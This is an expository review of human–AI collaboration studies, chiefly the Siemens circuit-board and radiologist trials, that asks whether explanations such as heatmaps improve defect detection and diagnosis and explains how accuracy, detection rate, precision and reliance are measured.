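# Whether AI Explanations Improve Defect Detection and Diagnosis, and How to Measure the Difference

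## What is compared and how decisions are scored

Factories and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) as a second opinion on images and measurements. A program analyses a photograph of a product, an X-ray or a set of test results and returns a prediction, often a score, and a person then decides. Many of these programs are neural networks with millions of adjustable parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular X-ray got a particular score. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed methods that attach a reason to a prediction, such as a coloured overlay on the image or a few sentences of text. They hope that inspectors and doctors who can see the grounds for a prediction will be better at telling good predictions from bad ones and will make fewer mistakes. Only an experiment with people can show whether that happens, and the result depends a good deal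 on what the experiment compares.

### The contrast that isolates the explanation

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to one of two screens for inspecting printed circuit boards. Both screens showed a photograph of the board, a photograph of a faultless board of the same type, and an AI quality score from 0 (most certainly defective) to 100 (most certainly faultless). One screen also showed a heatmap that marked suspicious parts of the board in yellow and red. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, and they clicked "approve" or "reject" for each board.

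One arm of the trial used black-box AI, which showed workers only the score and gave no reason for it. The other used explained AI, which showed the score and the heatmap. Both arms saw identical scores for identical boards under the same time limit, so the gap of 7.7 percentage points in their accuracy can come only from the heatmap or from chance. The heatmap could help inspectors by showing them where to look, even if they learn nothing about how the AI produced the score.

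Many studies make a different comparison, between people with explained AI and people with no AI at all. That difference has two parts:

$$A_{\text{explained}} - A_{\text{alone}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{black-box}} - A_{\text{alone}})}_{\text{effect of the prediction}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{explained}} - A_{\text{black-box}})}_{\text{effect of the explanation}}$$

where $A$ stands for the average accuracy of each group. If the prediction is good, the total can be large while the explanation contributes nothing, or even does harm.

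In an additional experiment, Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit-board task to non-experts recruited online, this time in three arms, with 430 people in the final sample. Mean balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on defective and on faultless boards) was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score, and 87.6% with the score and the heatmap. Someone who compared only the first and third arms would credit "explainable AI" with the whole 15.2-point gain, but the score alone accounts for 9.0 points and the heatmap for 6.2.

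Das, Happaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration between explainable artificial intelligence and pulmonologists*, could not make that split because they had no black-box arm. Lung specialists diagnosed 24 patients from reports of breathing tests. They diagnosed each case from the report alone, then again with the AI's suggested diseases on the screen. Each suggestion came with a bar chart of Shapley values, a game-theory measure of how strongly each test result counted for or against it. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 65.1% to 75.5% among 16 specialists in Leuven and, with a new set of cases, from 69.3% to 74.6% among 62 specialists across Europe.

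Nobody in that study saw the suggestions without the charts, so the suggestions may have produced the whole gain. Some of the gain may also come from reading each case twice, because every aided reading followed an unaided one. Das and colleagues acknowledge a possible learning effect. They also write that a controlled study with and without explanations is needed to establish how explanations affect automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine when it is wrong. Comparing people alone with people plus AI is a common design. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, covers 87 studies that made this comparison, and 76 of them had positive results. These studies provide a fair amount of evidence for AI assistance but leave the value of explanations open.

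Even a trial with both a black-box arm and an explanation arm can give misleading results if the black-box arm gets less information about the prediction. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave their comparison group both the predicted skin condition and the model's confidence in it. If they had shown the confidence only to the groups with explanations, they could not have separated its effect from that of the explanations.

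### Kinds of explanation

The heatmaps in the Siemens factory were anomaly heatmaps, produced by an AI trained on 200 photographs of faultless boards. It compares each new photograph with these using the structural similarity index, a standard measure that runs from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (perfect similarity) and takes account of patterns in the image instead of giving every pixel equal weight. The quality score is this index rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On the heatmap, the more a spot differs from the same place on faultless boards, the warmer its colour. This method suits factories because nobody has to list the possible defects in advance. However, red marks anything unusual, whether or not it is a defect, and dust or a change in the lighting can also cause errors.

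For chest X-rays Senoner and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last such layer and computes how much the score $y^c$ for a class $c$, say "lung lesion", would change with a small change in each cell. The average over all $Z$ cells of a map is that map's weight:

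$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds them all up and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Colour remains where the image contains patterns that raise the lesion score. The weights are a linear approximation to what the rest of the network does with the maps, and the result is coarse. For VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tried the method on, the result is a 14 by 14 grid that software stretches over the whole picture, so the exact outline of a coloured patch means little.

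A bounding box is a rectangle around the suspect area. Selvaraju and colleagues derived boxes from their heatmaps by keeping every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum and drawing a rectangle around the largest connected patch, which discards the smaller patches and all the shading. They tested the boxes on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs. The network's first guess was wrong in 30.4% of the images. The localisation error, which counts both wrong guesses and misplaced boxes, was 56.5%, so about a quarter of the images had a correct guess but a misplaced box.

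Xu and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation alongside Grad-CAM. One of them, similar-image retrieval, searches a collection of labelled pictures and displays those that resemble the new one and carry the label the AI has predicted. The drawback of matching the predicted label is that when the AI mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, the supporting pictures are all melanomas.

The other kind was text from GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images. An image classifier made the prediction, and GPT-4V then generated reasons for it. Such text can be fluent even when the prediction is wrong. For one harmless mole that the classifier had called a melanoma, the text included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is the first of the standard warning signs of melanoma, so a layperson would have had little reason to doubt the prediction.

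### Ground truth and the four outcomes

To score a decision, researchers compare it with the right answer, called the ground truth. Siemens supplied the ground truth for the 200 boards in the trial, of which 172 were faultless and 28 defective. In medicine, the ground truth is often harder to establish. For the breathing tests, two lung specialists agreed on each diagnosis using all the clinical data, which was much more than the readers (the clinicians who judge cases in a study) saw. If the specialists disagreed or had doubts, they chose another case. This makes the labels trustworthy, but it also excludes cases without a clear answer, so accuracy may well be higher in the study than in a clinic.

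When there are few positive cases, a single error in the ground truth can change the detection rate substantially. If one of the 28 boards labeled defective were in fact sound, an inspector who correctly passed it would have a detection rate 3.6 percentage points lower. The radiology experiment by Senoner and colleagues had only seven X-rays with a lesion, so one such error would lower the rate by 14 points.

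With "defective" or "diseased" as the positive label, each decision falls into one of four cells, and the table of the four counts is the confusion matrix. This is the matrix for the Siemens AI on its own, with every score below 90 treated as a flag:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Defective (28)** | 26 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) |
| **Faultless (172)** | 3 false positives (FP) | 169 true negatives (TN) |

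In their paper, Senoner and colleagues label the cells the other way round. They count a defective board as negative, so their "true negative rate" is what most people would call the detection rate.

The four counts also depend on the cutoff. A higher cutoff would flag more boards, perhaps including the two missed defects, but it could also increase the number of false alarms and could not reduce it.

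### From counts to measures

The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of defective boards that the inspector or the AI flags. Specificity is the share of faultless boards that the inspector or the AI passes.

$$\text{Detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{26}{28} = 92.9\%$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} = \frac{169}{172} = 98.3\%$$

Precision is the share of flagged boards that are defective. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of detection rate and specificity.

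$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{26}{29} = 89.7\%$$

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{92.9\% + 98.3\%}{2} = 95.6\%$$

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would be 195 out of 200, or 97.5%. But an inspector who passes every board without looking would still be right 172 times out of 200, an accuracy of 86%. The same inspector's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of a specificity of 100% and a detection rate of zero, which is no better than tossing a coin. One worker in the Siemens trial did approve every board, and the researchers excluded that person under a rule they had registered beforehand.

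Each missed defect among the 28 lowers balanced accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and each false alarm among the 172 good boards lowers it by 0.3, so one miss counts as much as about six false alarms. This ratio depends only on the mix of boards and would be 99 to one in a set with 1% defects. Very different inspectors can also get the same score. Someone who catches 99% of defects and passes 80% of good boards scores 89.5%, as does someone who catches 80% and passes 99%. Senoner and colleagues report the detection rate alongside balanced accuracy because they consider a missed defect worse than a needless rejection, and a missed lesion worse than an unnecessary CT scan.

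These measures assume a yes-or-no question. Diagnosis often means choosing among many diseases, and studies then count how often the first choice is right (top-1 accuracy) or how often the right disease appears anywhere on a short list. Xu and colleagues let primary care physicians name three candidates. Das and colleagues allowed up to four, and their 62 European specialists listed the right disease in 81.7% of cases before seeing the AI's suggestions and 90.4% after. Readers can raise this figure by writing longer lists, so studies should also check list length. In the Das study, the average number of additional diagnoses hardly changed, from 1.67 to 1.64.

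### Why precision does not carry over to the workplace

Detection rate and specificity each describe one kind of board, so adding more faultless boards to the pile leaves both as they were. Precision mixes the two kinds and depends on how common defects are. Writing $p$ for the share of defective boards,

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{detection rate}\times p}{\text{detection rate}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

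In the Siemens trial $p$ was 14%, which Senoner and colleagues acknowledge is higher than their participants would see at work. Suppose the same AI ran on a line where 1% of boards are defective. Out of 10,000 boards, it would flag about 93 of the 100 defective ones and about 173 of the 9,900 good ones. Its precision would be 93 out of 266, or 35%. About two in three alarms would be false, compared with roughly one in ten in the study.

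The drop in precision is steeper for chest X-rays. The AI in the radiology experiment flagged five of the seven X-rays with lesions and three of the 43 without, a precision of 62.5%. Senoner and colleagues put the frequency of lung nodules at roughly one in 500 chest X-rays. At that frequency, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 2%. Seven positive cases are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, so the 2% is only an order of magnitude, but no plausible correction would bring it near 62.5%.

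The calculation assumes that detection rate and specificity stay the same when defects become rare. They should for an AI with a fixed cutoff that sees the same sorts of boards. People are less predictable, since an inspector who sees one defect in a hundred boards may search less carefully than one who sees one in seven. Senoner and colleagues accept that the high share of defects may have influenced what participants expected, but argue that this mattered little for their comparison because both arms saw the same images. That argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect but less reassuring about its size.

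Even the difference in precision between two arms depends on the share of items that are defective. For example, if two groups of inspectors both catch 93% of defects, but one has a specificity of 98% and the other 99%, their precision is 88% and 94% when 14% of items are defective. When 1% are defective, it is 32% and 48%. An explanation that slightly reduces false alarms could therefore improve precision only a little in a study with many defects, but much more on a production line with few.

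## Why an explanation could help, do nothing or mislead

An inspector who sees an AI's verdict either accepts or rejects it. An explanation can therefore change the inspector's accuracy only by changing how often they accept correct verdicts or how often they accept wrong ones. How much each change matters depends on how often the AI is right.

### Two rates and the AI's accuracy

Take a task with two possible answers, such as "defective" and "faultless", and let $p$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right. In those cases the person is right whenever they agree with it, and the frequency of that agreement is the following rate, $F$. In the remaining cases the AI is wrong, and since there is only one other answer, the person is right whenever they reject the AI's. That frequency is the overruling rate, $O$. Its complement, $1-O$, measures over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice.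 Human accuracy $A$ is the weighted sum:

$$A = pF + (1-p)\,O$$

Suppose an explanation raises the following rate from 80% to 90% and lowers the overruling rate from 60% to 40%.

| AI accuracy | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% | +7 points |
| 60% | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% | −2 points |

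People respond to the explanation the same way in both rows. Its benefits and harms cancel out when the AI is right two thirds of the time. A trial with a very accurate AI can therefore show a benefit from an explanation that makes people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder real case. Written explanations raised the following rate from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the overruling rate fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop small enough to be chance. In a yes-or-no task, such a change would improve accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about a third of the time. The paper still warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect on agreement did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice.

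Overall agreement with the AI can't replace separate agreement rates for correct and incorrect advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who agree with it in two thirds of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only its mistakes, but 33.3% if they reject only correct advice.

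The identity also holds for defective and faultless boards separately, if $p$ is replaced by the AI's detection rate for defective boards and by its specificity for faultless ones. The Siemens AI misjudged only five of the 200 boards, so inspectors could have gained at most 4.4 points of balanced accuracy by overruling its errors. Some of the 7.7-point gain in that trial must therefore have come from inspectors following correct scores more often.

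When a task has more than two possible answers, someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI that is right on 10% of images in a task with 1,000 categories, and two people who can always tell when it is right. One is 80% accurate unaided and the other 50%. By accepting only its correct answers, the first reaches 82% and the second 55%. In diagnosis, too, the result depends on how well the clinician does after rejecting the AI's suggestion.

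### Something to check

An inspector who sees only a low quality score has to examine the whole board again. A red patch beside one connector narrows the search, and an inspector who knows what the connector should look like may be able to tell within seconds whether it is defective. Fok and Weld propose a general theory that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They use the example of a maze. If an AI only claims that a way out exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze, but if it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. They compare the path to the certificate of an NP-complete problem, which a computer can check quickly even though solving the problem is slow.

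Most explanations in the research literature do not let people verify the AI's answer. The bar charts in the lung study by Das and colleagues showed which test results counted towards a disease, but a doctor who accepts every bar still does not know whether the patient has it. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments by whether people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone, a standard called complementary performance. All five results where the explanation allowed verification met the standard. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people also met it when given only predictions and confidence scores. All 29 results are consistent with the view that explanations help people reach this standard only when they allow verification, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations did so when the results were already public. The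 standard is also stricter than a comparison with AI that gives no explanation, because an explanation can improve people's performance without making them better than the AI alone.

Heatmaps fall somewhere in between. If a heatmap highlights a visible crack, an inspector can confirm the defect. If it highlights a speck of dust, the inspector can tell that this particular alarm is false, but not that the rest of the board is sound. Fok and Weld add that an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, in which case the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead a careful person to reject a correct answer. Verification also takes knowledge of the task, which is a reason to expect a heatmap to help a radiologist more than a layperson.

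People may not check an AI's explanation, because checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI's answer against the ease of accepting that answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, but have no effect when checking it is as laborious as doing the task.

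Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilots. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The line made no difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 squares. The researchers had predicted a reduction at 25 by 25 but did not find one. At 50 by 50, the line reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis also found higher accuracy.

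The form of the explanation also affected over-reliance. It was higher when the path was given as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was shown as a line, and no different from when people saw only the answer. In a small group of 15 people who saw a line that turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

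These experiments show that an explanation can help people catch an AI's errors, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had built in a visible flaw for every wrong answer. Without such a flaw, a heatmap for a wrong diagnosis may look just like one for a correct diagnosis.

### Persuasion without information

An explanation might also make people more inclined to agree, whatever the truth. Suppose it wins them over in a fixed share $k$ of the cases in which they would otherwise have rejected the AI's answer. The following rate then rises by $k(1-F)$ and the overruling rate falls by $kO$. Putting both into the identity gives

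$$\text{change in accuracy} = k\,[\,p(1-F) - (1-p)O\,] = k\,(p - A)$$

An explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI moves their accuracy a fraction $k$ of the way from their own level to the AI's. If $k$ is a quarter, someone who scores 78% with a 90% accurate AI gains 3 points, and someone who scores 72% with a 60% accurate AI loses 3. Persuasion alone cannot make people more accurate than the AI. Fok and Weld suspect that it explains many of the favourable results in the literature, because those results came from tasks in which the AI far outperformed people, and people given explanations still did not outperform the AI.

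Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether explanations persuade people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied predictions that were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw reasons written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons made participants agree more often with both right and wrong predictions, but did not measurably change their accuracy. The formula implies this result if participants were already about as accurate as the AI, because persuasion would then do little to raise or lower their accuracy.

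People who cannot judge an answer for themselves should be easier to persuade. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to university entrance problems that were too hard for them. Half of the answers were right. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones (the latter calculated from the published figures). Adding an argument for the answer raised these shares to 75% and 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is a little harsh, since acceptance rose more for right answers and the share of correct judgements rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. Participants who saw arguments both for and against the answer did better, accepting 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Each group had 25 people,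 so none of these figures is precise.

Persuasion may also affect only people's confidence. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction. When they then saw an explanation, they became more confident but no more accurate.

### Highlights and the rest of the image

A highlight can do harm even if nobody finds it convincing, because it changes where people look and when they stop looking. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), 163 people searched for a letter T among Ls on a grainy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks and found 63% of the targets. For another group, a red circle surrounded the target in three quarters of the displays that had one, and an L in the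 rest. That group found 89% of the circled targets but only 42% of the uncircled ones.

The circles still raised the overall detection rate to 78%. The losses seem to come from people ending their search too early. On displays with a circle but no target, this group stopped searching after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds in the group without marks. In a third group, whose circles marked the target only a quarter of the time, misplaced circles did no measurable harm. People apparently learn how far to trust the marks, so a misplaced mark may do more harm when it comes from a more reliable AI.

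Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found a similar pattern when they trained novices to look for masses in mammograms. Misses were rarest when a red box surrounded the mass and most common when the box was elsewhere. Boxes on images without a mass also led to more false alarms, so the marks affected the decision as well as the search. A mild warning about the boxes did not help. Telling people to ignore the boxes reduced the errors from misplaced ones, without increasing misses when the box was in the right place. But when only one image in ten contained a cancer, this instruction reduced false alarms but not misses.

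Delaying the computer's marks may also help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched each mammogram before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start. But they benefited less from correct marks, missing 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% for people who saw the marks from the start.

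Marks may lead experienced readers to search more of an image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) followed the gaze of three radiologists as they read 96 chest X-rays with and without correctly placed boxes. With the boxes, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lung. But they read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so familiarity with the images may partly explain why they searched less without boxes. The paper also cites a mammography study in which AI marks led readers to look at less of the breast, although their accuracy improved.

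All these experiments compare marks with no marks, so the gain from 63% to 78% includes the effect of the prediction itself. If participants in both arms of a trial see the score, the attention effects should still occur, because only one arm is shown a coloured patch.

### What an explanation can add

Decision theory sets a limit on all of this. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how likely every pattern in the data is to go with each true state. Write $R$ for the best average score such an agent can reach with given information, $X$ for the features of the case, $\hat{Y}$ for the AI's prediction and $Z$ for the explanation. If a program computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, then

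$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

The ideal agent could work out $Z$ without help, so seeing it changes nothing. The same is true of the prediction if the agent has everything that went into the model.

Unlike an ideal agent, real inspectors may overlook a hairline crack that is plainly in the photograph, or see it and misjudge what it means. By this argument, an explanation can help only by letting people use information they would otherwise miss or misjudge. A heatmap may draw their attention to the crack or help them estimate whether the AI is right on this board. Similar cases with known diagnoses are a partial exception, because they can teach a real doctor something new even though they add nothing for the ideal agent, who already knows how images relate to diagnoses.

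Guo and colleagues derive three quantities from this. The first is the gap $R_X - R_\varnothing$ between the best possible score with full use of the features and the best score from knowing only how common each answer is. On the Siemens boards, where passing everything is 86% accurate, the gap is at most 14 points. The gap is the same for every kind of explanation, and if it is small, no explanation is worth testing. The second replaces $R_\varnothing$ with the best score an ideal agent could reach from people's own decisions, which leaves only the information that people are not yet using. The third is the difference in average score between people with and without the explanation, which is the treatment effect that a randomised trial estimates.

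$R_X$ limits the final score, not the gain, so people who do worse than the base rate without an explanation can gain more than the first quantity. The limit is also hard to calculate for images. No two X-rays are identical, so in a naive calculation each one would appear to reveal its diagnosis perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, so their result is an estimate that depends on the grouping.

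They applied the method to two earlier experiments with text. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which they did poorly without explanations. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10).

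In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, which most readers can do unaided. The effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from −2 points to +1. Guo and colleagues calculate that the explanations contained almost no information that was not already in people's own decisions, and they argue that a pilot without explanations would have shown this in advance. They made that argument after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

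The result for random highlights is the hardest to reconcile with the view that explanations help by conveying information. Highlighting random words cannot help a reader verify anything, yet it produced most of the gain. The highlights plausibly persuaded people to agree with the AI more often, which helps when people are bad at the task, but highlights of any kind may also make people read more carefully. The real highlights did 3 points better than the random ones, but the intervals overlap.

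Guo and colleagues also dispute the verifiability theory. They argue that an explanation can be useful even if nobody can use it to check the answer, for example if it shows signs that the model is unreliable on that type of case. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Fok and Weld's claim is about complementary performance. An explanation that makes people more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI, does not contradict it.

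### What to expect from the trials

If people use an explanation to check the AI, both the following rate and the overruling rate should rise, and people may become more accurate than the AI. If the explanation only persuades them, the following rate should rise while the overruling rate falls, and their accuracy should move towards the AI's without passing it. Researchers can measure both rates, as Senoner and colleagues did in their factory trial.

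The largest gains should come from an accurate AI whose explanations a trained person can check quickly, on a task that is hard to do unaided. The effect should be close to zero where people already do well, or where checking the explanation takes as long as the task itself. Explanations are likely to make performance worse when the AI is wrong and its reasons sound plausible, a situation that researchers have created on purpose. They can also make performance worse when the AI is right but highlights the wrong place. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in the highlighted area may pass a defective board that they would have rejected based on the AI's score alone.

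## The randomised trial with factory workers and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues ran three experiments comparing an AI score alone with a score and a heatmap. The participants were workers at the Siemens factory, radiologists in the United States, and laypeople recruited online. The factory and online experiments took place in the summer of 2021 and the radiology experiment in early 2024. The researchers released all three in a preprint in June 2024, and *Scientific Reports* published the study that December, according to the publication list of MCML, a Munich machine-learning centre to which two of the researchers belong. The preprint gives the rates at which participants followed and overruled the AI in every arm that had it, so readers can work out where each gain came from.

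### One design, two professions

All 56 available workers on one shift in Zug took part. They included production workers, quality engineers and team leaders, and all knew the products. The analysis covers 48 of them, with an average of 13.8 years of work experience. The researchers randomly assigned each person to black-box AI or explained AI after a tutorial. Of the 48 people analysed, 22 had black-box AI and 26 had explained AI.

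Because workers were randomly assigned, the arms differ in eyesight, skill and attitudes to machines only by chance. Workers in the explained arm had been at Siemens for 15.4 years on average, compared with 11.9 years in the black-box arm. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance in a group this small, and the effect of the heatmap stays about the same after adjusting for it.

Each worker judged the 200 boards in random order. The boards were of four types, with 43 faultless and seven defective boards of each. Each defective board had a component that was missing, wrong, faulty or mounted the wrong way round. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, which matches the pace of the real job. They could not return to a board after submitting a decision. They received their normal salary and no bonus.

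The radiology experiment copied this design online. The final sample was 113 radiologists, 61 with black-box AI and 52 with explained AI. Their pay did not depend on their performance. For each of 50 chest X-rays, they answered whether at least one lung lesion was visible. Seven of the X-rays (14%) had a lesion, the same proportion as defects in the factory. The radiologists could enlarge any part of an image by moving the mouse over it, and those in the explained arm saw the heatmap beside the enlarged view. The radiologists also had 35 minutes in total, or an average of 42 seconds per image.

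The AI for the X-rays was DenseNet121, a convolutional network with 121 layers. Other researchers had already trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients to recognise ten findings, one of which was a lung lesion. Its raw output for each finding is a probability. Senoner and colleagues wanted a score like the one in the factory, so they converted the lesion probability in three steps:

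1. They looked for the probability threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on a separate set of X-rays.
2. They inverted the probabilities, so that a low number meant a likely lesion.
3. They stretched each side of the threshold separately. Suspicious X-rays received scores from 0 to 90 and the others scores from 90 to 100.

A radiology score of 80 does not mean a 20% chance of a lesion, although it looks like a percentage. Radiologists could be sure only of which side of 90 an image fell on. The factory score, a rescaled measure of similarity, is no easier to interpret. A heatmap may well add more to scores like these than to a well-calibrated probability.

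Like the factory workers, the radiologists in both arms saw the same scores and knew the cutoff of 90. The researchers told no one in either experiment how often the AI was wrong.

The researchers also preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and exclusion rules publicly in advance. They predicted that explained AI would (1) beat no AI on both balanced accuracy and detection rate, (2) beat black-box AI on the same two measures, (3) make people's performance more uniform, and (4) raise the following rate. They did not test the first hypothesis on professionals, because a third arm, without AI, would have left too few people in the two that mattered most.

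The paper's introduction predicts that heatmaps will also raise the overruling rate, but none of the four hypotheses is about that rate. The results for the overruling rate are therefore exploratory, while those for the following rate test a registered prediction.

### Fewer misses and fewer false alarms in the factory

The preprint reports mean balanced accuracy and mean detection rate for each arm, but not specificity. Because balanced accuracy is the simple average of the other two, specificity follows from them:

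$$\text{Specificity} = 2\times\text{balanced accuracy} - \text{detection rate}$$

The formula is linear, so it holds for a group's average as well as for one person. For example, it gives 2 × 79.1% − 90.4% = 67.8% for the radiologists with black-box AI.

| | Detection rate | Specificity (derived for people) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Black-box AI | 82.0% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
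| Explained AI | 93.0% | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| AI alone | 92.9% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Black-box AI | 90.4% | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Explained AI | 90.4% | 77.2% | 83.8% |
| AI alone | 71.4% | 93.0% | 82.2% |

In the factory, the heatmap helped workers both catch defective boards and pass good ones. The average worker with black-box AI missed five of the 28 defective boards and rejected about eight of the 172 good ones. With the heatmap, the average worker missed two defective boards and rejected fewer than one good one. Catching more defects accounts for 5.5 of the 7.7 points gained in balanced accuracy, and rejecting fewer good boards accounts for the other 2.2.

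The 7.7-point improvement has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 12 points. The effect is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. The paper's abstract reports a fivefold drop in the median error rate, but the mean shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy fell only threefold, from 11.4 to 3.7 points. The median describes the worker in the middle of the group, whereas the mean also reflects those who did badly.

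Workers with heatmaps also varied less in performance, consistent with the third hypothesis. A factory manager may care about this as much as about average performance, because a weak inspector can let faulty boards reach customers even if the other inspectors are skilled.

Workers in the black-box arm did worse than the AI alone. If they had rejected every board with a score below 90 and approved the rest, their balanced accuracy would have been 95.6%, which is 7 points higher than they achieved using their own judgement. Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on average, because they caught the same share of defects and raised fewer false alarms. Individually, 19 of the 26 (73.1%) beat the AI.

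Heatmaps did not slow the workers down. Workers' median times per board averaged 5.01 seconds in the black-box AI arm and 4.88 seconds in the explained AI arm. Senoner and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps improved the work without reducing productivity. That seems right for the job as a whole. But 86% of the boards were faultless, so the medians mostly reflect time spent on good boards, and would not change much if workers spent more or less time on suspicious ones.

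### Only fewer false alarms in the clinic

The radiologists gained 4.7 points of balanced accuracy from the heatmap, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 8 points. They detected 90.4% of lesions in both arms, an average of 6.3 of the seven, so the whole gain came from specificity, which rose from about 68% to about 77%. Of the 43 X-rays without a lesion, the average radiologist flagged 14 with black-box AI and 10 with explained AI.

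Senoner and colleagues find it unsurprising that detection did not differ. They argue that radiologists are cautious with or without a heatmap, because a missed lesion can be fatal whereas a false alarm leads to another scan. This explanation is plausible but came after the fact, since the team had registered the hypothesis that the detection rate would rise.

Precision was 6.4 percentage points higher with heatmaps. This is a useful way to express the result but not a second finding, because when two groups see the same images and detect the same share of lesions, their precision can differ only if their numbers of false alarms differ.

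The share of false alarms was very high. The AI alone flagged eight of the 50 X-rays, while the average radiologist flagged 20 with black-box AI and 16 with explained AI. In ordinary practice, according to the paper, about one in 500 images shows a lung nodule. If radiologists there flagged healthy X-rays as often as they did in the trial, then for each X-ray with a nodule they would raise about 160 false alarms without heatmaps and 114 with them, too many for any hospital to follow up. The participants were evidently much readier to report a lesion than they would be at work, perhaps because they were asked only about lesions. That left much room for improvement, and radiologists who start with fewer false alarms might gain less from a heatmap.

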